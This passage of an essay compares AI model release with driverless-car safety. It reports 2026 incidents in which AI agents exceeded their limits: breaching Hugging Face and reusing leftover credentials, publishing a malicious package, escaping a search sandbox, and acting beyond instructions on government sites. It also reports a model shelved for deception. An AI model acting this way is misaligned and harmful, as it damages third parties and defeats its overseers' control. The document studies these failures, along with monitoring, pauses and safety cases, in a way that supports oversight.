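OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that caused the breach and restricted access to it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*. Cleaning up was harder because agents had copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it. Shutting down a model also leaves a risk that parking a faulty car does not, because another model may use what the first left behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different internal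 model found security material left by earlier agents and used it to gain new administrator access.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, where it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open, so the models reached real systems without breaking out.

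One model published a malicious package in a real public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Taking the package down could prevent further downloads but not undo what had already run. An older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer research model stopped once it recognised this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

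Anthropic may have been the slowest to notice, since it found the first three cases only because a competitor's trouble prompted it to check. Misconfiguration was not limited to one company. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a firm that tests its models, had also connected an exercise to the internet by mistake, and that the name of the exercise's fictional target happened to match a real web address.

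### The September pause

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. For its stronger models, it extended its monitoring to all such training and testing with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for an alert and gives staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the run. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored training or testing requires.

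On 20 September, soon after the new system was introduced, a model in training that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the restrictions and sent its research question to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

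| Incident | From the start to the alarm | From the alarm to the stop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About two days | About two days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Eight days | OpenAI began stopping runs the same day |
| Escape of 20 September | 15 minutes | More than two and a half hours |

Going from eight days to 15 minutes is real progress, even allowing for the differences between the incidents. OpenAI applied what it had learned in July, and this worked in September. But the September incident also revealed a fault that the July one hadn't, because nobody had tried an automatic stop in July.

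OpenAI stopped the affected run and, about five days later, suspended all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The suspension ended on 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its argument for safety had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to retrain the model from a fresh start and said it expected to need more pauses as AI develops.

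OpenAI's training now runs offline, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. If OpenAI had had that system in September, and the person who acknowledged the alert had given the order at once, the run would have ended within 19 minutes of the escape. The system would have made almost no difference in July, because nobody knew for eight days that there was anything to stop. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company set its own models to attack the new defences, and that they found further routes to the internet.

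### Harm before release

These cases offer considerable support for iterative deployment. Real work exposed failures that tests had missed, restricting access to a small group of users limited most of the damage, and the developer improved its safeguards before widening access. If OpenAI had released the long-running model to everyone based on its test results, thousands of customers might have discovered the same behaviour in their own systems.

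Much of the harm reached outsiders while the models were still unreleased. Hugging Face was attacked without having chosen to try a risky product, and it got nothing in return. If a model can break out of its test, each extra month of testing puts other people at risk and gives the public none of the model's benefits. Testing for longer therefore isn't necessarily the safe option, as people usually assume when they weigh it against releasing a model now.

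The released version may even be safer than the one used in research. OpenAI measured how often models attacked the infrastructure around them in the same cybersecurity test, and found that ChatGPT's instructions and controls could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. That doesn't justify an earlier release, because OpenAI could have used more of those controls in research all along. OpenAI has since applied its strictest safeguards to internal development as well as release.

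Driverless cars offer a close parallel. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian before Uber had any driverless service to sell. The comparison holds up well here because, with both AI and cars, people outside the company carried some of the risk of testing, and the most effective precautions, a second operator and a working monitor, didn't require better software. Cars are easier to contain during testing, since engineers can use a closed track and no car has yet left one on its own.

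In the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's four cases, the models were doing what testers had asked them to do, which was to hack, and with safeguards reduced. That wasn't true of the posted result or the September escape, where the tasks were to train a small model and to answer a research question. Condon also reports that OpenAI agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions, in one case by reposting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. In June, according to TechSpot, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site, and OpenAI didn't notify the authorities until September. The company says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records.

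As with Cruise's crashes, nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate from these incidents. The companies that report the most incidents may also be the ones that looked hardest for them. A developer with weaker monitoring than OpenAI's would have found and published fewer incidents, so it would look safer.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In all these cases, the developer still controlled the model. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, every user had it within about a day. With open weights, each user's copy works without any contact with the developer. The developer can delete the original download and publish a better version, but neither changes the copies people already have. People will also have modified some of those copies and passed them on under other names.

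The formula for a car that turns out worse than human drivers put the extra deaths at (*a* − *h*) × *m* × *t*, where *t* was the number of months before anyone withdrew it. Reading *a* and *h* as harm per unit of use, with and without the model, and *m* as use per month, a release of open weights needs another term:

$$(a-h) \times m \times (t + fT).$$

*f* is the share of use that stays on the faulty version after the developer withdraws it, and *T* is the number of months that use continues. If 5 percent of use stays on the faulty version for ten years, *fT* is six months. A developer who found the fault within a week would then be responsible for about 27 times as much harm as if it had hosted the model. The people who keep the old version also won't be a random sample of users, since criminals, for example, have the most reason to keep a model that helps with fraud.

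Weights stay private only if the people and computers that hold them keep them secure. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Theft would also put weights in outsiders' hands. OpenAI could quarantine the main model behind the Hugging Face attack only because its agents had stolen other people's secrets and not their own weights.

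Permanence also has advantages. No developer can change everybody's open model overnight, so a bad update like GPT-4o's would spread more slowly, and researchers can repeat an experiment years later on the same version. For a model too weak to do serious damage, those benefits may well outweigh the ability to recall it. But a developer has to make this judgement before release, using tests that miss some problems, and can't revise it afterwards.

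### What else outlasts a rollback

Other developers can reproduce a model's capabilities without access to its weights. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of those in the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI's Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which companies can use advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers everywhere have the same tools. On that view, withdrawing one dangerous model mostly gives people more time to repair their software. That time is valuable if they use it, but the withdrawal alone doesn't restore the situation that existed before the release. An ability may also be harder to keep secret once a developer has announced it, because competitors then know that it is worth looking for.

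Users can also resist a withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days. Some had grown attached to it, and others had built their work around how it responded. OpenAI could technically remove the model at any time, but doing so upset people who depended on it. A company that fears losing customers may hesitate to withdraw a model even when it has a good safety reason.

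Driverless cars could end up in the same position. Waymo was able to park its fleet that evening in December because San Franciscans had other ways to get home. In RAND's early-release scenario, automated vehicles eventually do 80 percent of all driving. By then, many people might not own a car they can drive themselves, or might be out of practice at driving. A regulator who found a fault in most of the automated vehicles would have to choose between leaving them on the road and stopping most of the country's traffic.

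## Safety cases and release decisions: what must be shown, and to whom

A regulator can avoid that choice only by judging the vehicles before most people depend on them. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a company seeking such a judgement writes a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The company states its claim and explains why the evidence supports that claim, so that someone else can look for the weak point.

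### One claim, from hazard to evidence

Suppose a company claims that its car will not hit a pedestrian who walks into the road ahead. The operational design domain is city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and dry weather. The example is invented, but the steps are those McDermid and colleagues describe.

Engineers begin with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm. Here, the hazard is that the car keeps moving towards a person it could have stopped for. Engineers go through a list of prompts to find out how this might happen. For "omission", they ask why the car might fail to brake, and for "commission", why it might brake when nobody is there. They need to ask both, because a car that brakes for shadows will cause rear-end collisions.

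They then trace each problem back to a cause they can do something about. Low sun might blind the camera, for example, so they add lidar, which doesn't rely on daylight. Next they work out how far the sensors need to see. At 30 mph, the car covers 13.4 metres every second. If the software takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in

$$13.4 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 19.5 \text{ metres.}$$

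The car has to recognise a pedestrian from about 20 metres away. It would need 29 metres on a wet road, where it might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, and 39 metres on a dry road at 45 mph. If the car reliably recognises dummies from 25 metres on a test track, that supports the safety claim within the domain, but not in the rain or on a faster road.

| Step | In this example |
|---|---|
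| Hazard | The car keeps moving towards a pedestrian it could have stopped for |
| Possible cause | Low sun blinds the camera |
| Control | Lidar detects the pedestrian separately |
| Requirement | Recognition from at least 20 metres |
| Evidence | Track tests in low sun, simulations, records of supervised driving |
| Condition | The car pulls over if it starts to rain |

Engineers also try to ensure that no single failure can cause the hazard. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if one miss in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as thick smoke, they both miss about 11 pedestrians in a million. About 10 of those 11 misses come from the shared cause, so the company would do better to test the car in smoke than to buy a slightly better camera.

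A car can also be dangerous when every part works as intended. If this car is travelling at 30 mph and somebody steps out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead, it will hit them. The company could make it slow to just under 20 mph beside parked vehicles, or admit that the claim doesn't cover such cases. Cruise's car was also following its design when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

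A company can write a safety case before release, when it has no crash record to show. If the car later hits someone it should have detected, investigators know which claims in the safety case to check first. But a safety case doesn't prove that a car is safer than human drivers, and it can't cover a hazard nobody thought of.

### Why this is harder for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has no defined setting like the 30 mph street. Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework, for example, set a threshold for models that can acquire the resources to run more copies of themselves. McDermid and colleagues point out that this ability could be used to search for signs of cancer or to make pictures of cats. Engineers can't say what the hazard is, or how good a safeguard has to be, until they know the setting.

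The car industry has tried to assess parts without knowing how a manufacturer will use them. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric motor. One manufacturer might put a motor on each wheel, while another might use a single motor for the rear axle. If a motor fails suddenly, it could pull the first car to one side but merely slow the second. In the researchers' experience, allowing for every possible arrangement is harder than analysing a real design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

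The standards of evidence also differ widely. Safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations. A developer would need about three million trials in a row without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate per operation is below one in a million. When McDermid and colleagues were writing, tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) often found success rates in the tens of percent. Whether that makes a model unacceptably dangerous depends on what a jailbreak lets somebody do, so they don't conclude that the models were. A rude joke is harmless, but usable instructions for a weapon might be intolerable even once.

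Engineers can trace a dangerous dose from a medical pump to a sticking valve, but nobody can yet reliably trace an AI model's faults to particular weights among billions. Developers therefore test what a model does, retrain it and test again. They also change models often, whereas traditional safety reviews focus mostly on one decision to deploy.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument that a safety case for advanced AI could use:

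- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Other safeguards would stop it.
- It could cause one but reliably behaves well.
- A trusted AI adviser judges it safe.

As models improve, developers can no longer rely on the first argument, that the model is unable to cause the harm. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A safety case for that danger would have to rely on safeguards and the model's good behaviour, which are harder to demonstrate than inability, especially when the model may detect that it is being tested. McDermid and colleagues are most sceptical of the last argument, since an adviser trained on similar data could share the model's faults.

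One proposal is to have a developer write a safety case while a separate team writes a "risk case" against it, and to send both to a regulator. This wouldn't supply a deployment setting missing from the safety case, but it would make the omission harder to hide.

### What a restricted use restores

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to suggest diagnoses for adults in its emergency department, with a doctor making the final decision. The prompts that engineers use for machines make sense again here. An omission would be missing a heart attack, and a commission would be suggesting a disease the patient doesn't have. The hospital can compare the tool with its own doctors, as Microsoft compared its diagnostic system with generalists, and stop using it if results get worse.

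The patients and tasks for which the hospital approves the tool play the same role as a car's operational design domain, and they have to be just as specific. McDermid and colleagues ask whether a driverless car designed for France would be safe in Germany, where a familiar road sign might mean something else, or be a different size, which would change how far away the car can read it. A diagnostic tool could likewise fail at a hospital that records blood tests in different units. If the developer updates the model, the hospital's evidence may no longer apply, so the hospital needs the right to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

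Restricting a general model to one purpose doesn't make the underlying model safe. A doctor could be using a well-tested tool built on the model while someone else uses the same model to write malware, and a hospital can do nothing if the model's weights are stolen. McDermid and colleagues therefore divide a safety case into modules, with separate arguments about the general model, its purpose-specific version, the wider system around it and the ethics of using it. They would divide responsibility among regulators in a similar way. A maritime agency can judge an AI that plans voyages, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to judge the same model's effect on elections, so a national AI regulator would have to do that.

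As a compromise, a developer could first release a model only for uses that have a decent safety case, much as Waymo began with a few neighbourhoods. The developer would have to enforce those limits, because labelling a general chatbot as medical would do little to restrict how it is used.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI has moved towards this kind of argument, but mostly for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

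Under the guidelines, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, one employee looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research leader, any of whom can veto the run. A new problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

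Giving each reviewer a veto is a demanding rule. If three reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, a single veto would stop seven in eight flawed runs, while a majority vote would stop only half. But these reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, so they may well miss the same flaws.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the path from training to release into research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

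Before a model leaves its sandbox, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. Staff can then give it access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. Public release requires further tests and a published report, and outside groups also test the most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI can hold the model back if the evidence falls short.

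These steps resemble Waymo's move from supervised to rider-only driving, and they address some of the objections to releasing a model straight to everyone. But OpenAI decides what counts as enough evidence. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

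OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, comes somewhat closer to a safety case. OpenAI promises to write down why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. To judge whether a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the problem of a series of releases that each look harmless compared with the last. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it leaves out harm spread thinly over many people, such as a large number of small frauds.

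### If a rival releases a riskier model

The Decoder reported that the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase.

The exception probably still applies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't include it, but it also doesn't replace the older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and its September announcement about Astra linked to the April 2025 update of that document.

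One reasonable argument for the clause is that removing a protection from OpenAI's model adds less risk if criminals can already use a rival's model without it. But a second unprotected model gives criminals an alternative if the rival withdraws its model. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could also lower the standard for all of them. A regulator wouldn't let a carmaker fit weaker brakes just because a competitor's were worse.

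Other developers have assigned the decision differently. In 2025, according to the comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Google DeepMind sent its response plans to internal safety councils once a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic's policy at that time called for an "affirmative case" for some advanced models, identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. This is closer to a safety case than a list of test scores is, because the burden is on the company to argue that the model is safe enough. Both companies still made the final decision themselves.

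### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day that it published its training guidelines, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

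OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before its developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic, so it probably hurt the company. OpenAI learned that the model was deceptive without releasing it, which shows that tests before release can be good enough to stop a model, even though they miss some faults.

It is less clear what standard the model had to meet. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as the original GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The standard therefore looks more like a comparison with the previous model than a fixed limit. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher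 rate than earlier OpenAI models, and a relative standard would allow the same fault in the next release.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it, because a company earns more if it has the best model on the market, and its competitors may be less careful. One reader replied that only the company that made the model can decide not to release it. That is true of a voluntary decision, but a public agency can also have a say, as with driverless cars.

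### Who else can say no

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and regulators don't test every car before it goes on sale. Carmakers need an exemption only for unusual designs such as Zoox's. But California requires a permit to run driverless cars, and the federal government can order a recall. When California suspended Cruise's permits, it published its reasons, so the public could see what Cruise had done wrong and other companies could learn what the state expected.

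The US government's power over AI models is newer and much less clear. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

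| | Driverless cars in California | Frontier models in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The company needs a state permit | The developer can volunteer access |
| After release | The state can suspend the permit, and federal regulators can order a recall | The government has used export controls to force a withdrawal |
| Public standard | Permit rules and published grounds for suspension | In early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework |

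The government can stop a release, at least when the developer hosts the model, but it has not said publicly what a developer has to show. Officials may need some secrecy, since explaining exactly how a model could attack a power grid would help attackers, but they could still publish the kind of evidence they want. Unless they do, a developer can't prepare a proper safety case, and nobody else can tell whether officials stopped a dangerous model or punished a company they disliked.

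On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates. The complaint has some merit, because a large developer can afford evaluators more easily than a small one. Congress could limit the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

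Amodei also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. This wait would not apply to public release. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days on its own, which Amodei considers enough to stop a new model from immediately improving its successor. That is a short time in which to find hidden faults. OpenAI's agents left their first message to each other 68 days before the alarm that stopped them, so a 14-day wait would have ended long before anyone understood the problem. Better monitoring should make a short wait more useful, but only for faults that the monitors recognise.

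OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release. It also wants lawmakers to act now and improve the rules later, so that "perfect does not become the enemy of good". RAND used nearly the same phrase about driverless cars. This reasoning may apply better to rules than to models, because a legislature can amend a weak testing law, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

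*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This is better than asking the public to trust OpenAI's own tests. But the assessors work there by invitation and can't suspend a permit, and companies with more to hide don't have to invite assessors at all.

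### People who never agreed to the risk

Someone who gets into a driverless taxi accepts at least some of its risk, but a pedestrian in front of it has not accepted any. Hugging Face had not accepted any risk either when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

Requiring everyone's consent would rule out ordinary cars too, because drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission. The more important question is whether the new system adds to the risk people already face. If a driverless car replaces a human driver and is less likely to hit pedestrians, a pedestrian who never agreed to it is still safer. This argument works only if the car is safer for pedestrians, not just safer overall.

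Non-users of AI have no such guarantee. A person who loses money to an AI-written fraud faces a risk that may not have existed before, and may get no benefit from the model that wrote it. Some non-users do benefit, for example when a doctor's AI finds a disease or a programmer's AI repairs a security flaw. But these benefits may not reach the people who are harmed, so a large total benefit isn't enough to answer someone who objects to being put at risk for other people's convenience.

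McDermid and colleagues think a safety case should identify who bears the risks and who gets the benefits, and that the affected people or their representatives should accept the trade-off. For roads, a city or state government can represent most of the people its decision affects. This consent is imperfect because residents who voted against driverless cars still have to share the street with them, but they can complain to an official with the power to act.

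### What surveys can justify

The figures that Koopman and Widen cite come from a survey of what traffic risks people would accept, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people about different levels of risk. Some judged risks from self-driving vehicles and others judged risks from human drivers. By comparing the levels that equal shares of each group accepted, the researchers estimated that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. The hundredfold figure is the reduction in risk that half of the respondents wanted.

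Waymo's record on both injury crashes and serious crashes already falls between these standards, but it couldn't show a hundredfold reduction in deaths any time soon. Even with no deaths, that would take about 27 billion miles, or roughly 130 years at its present pace. A regulator who required the stricter standard would be demanding evidence that no company could produce.

Later studies help explain why people demand such safe self-driving cars. Michael Nees found in 2019 that most American drivers in an online sample rated themselves as safer than average and wanted self-driving cars to be even safer than they considered themselves. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people demanded extremely high levels of safety because they thought they drove more safely than average and distrusted algorithms.

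Some of these drivers must be wrong about themselves, but the demand isn't foolish. Suppose a careful driver is half as likely to crash as the average driver. Riding in a car that is 10 percent safer than the average driver would expose careful drivers to 80 percent more risk than driving themselves, which is a good reason not to ride in it. But the same people would be safer crossing the road on foot if average drivers switched to such cars, assuming the improvement extends to pedestrians. So people's answers about which cars they would ride in shouldn't decide which cars they allow on the road.

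In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 percent includes both people who would accept a good safety case and people whom no evidence would satisfy. The question was also about building superhuman AI, so we can infer little from it about whether to release a better chatbot. Still, the result is strong evidence against any claim that Americans have agreed to a race to build superhuman AI.

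Survey answers can show that the public wants a margin of safety, or that a release is likely to cause a backlash. They can also help a regulator decide how to weigh a pedestrian's death against a passenger's, because that is a question about values. But they can't show how dangerous a model is. Most respondents have no way to say what proof would make a model "proven safe", and a safety case has to supply that. Answers also depend on a question's wording, since people may ask for a very safe car if the question doesn't mention the deaths that happen while they wait, and answer differently if it does.

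It also matters whom researchers ask. A survey of San Franciscans about driverless taxis would reach the people most exposed to them, but a survey of Americans about AI leaves out most of the people an American model could affect. One of those left out is the Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after a referral from OpenAI.
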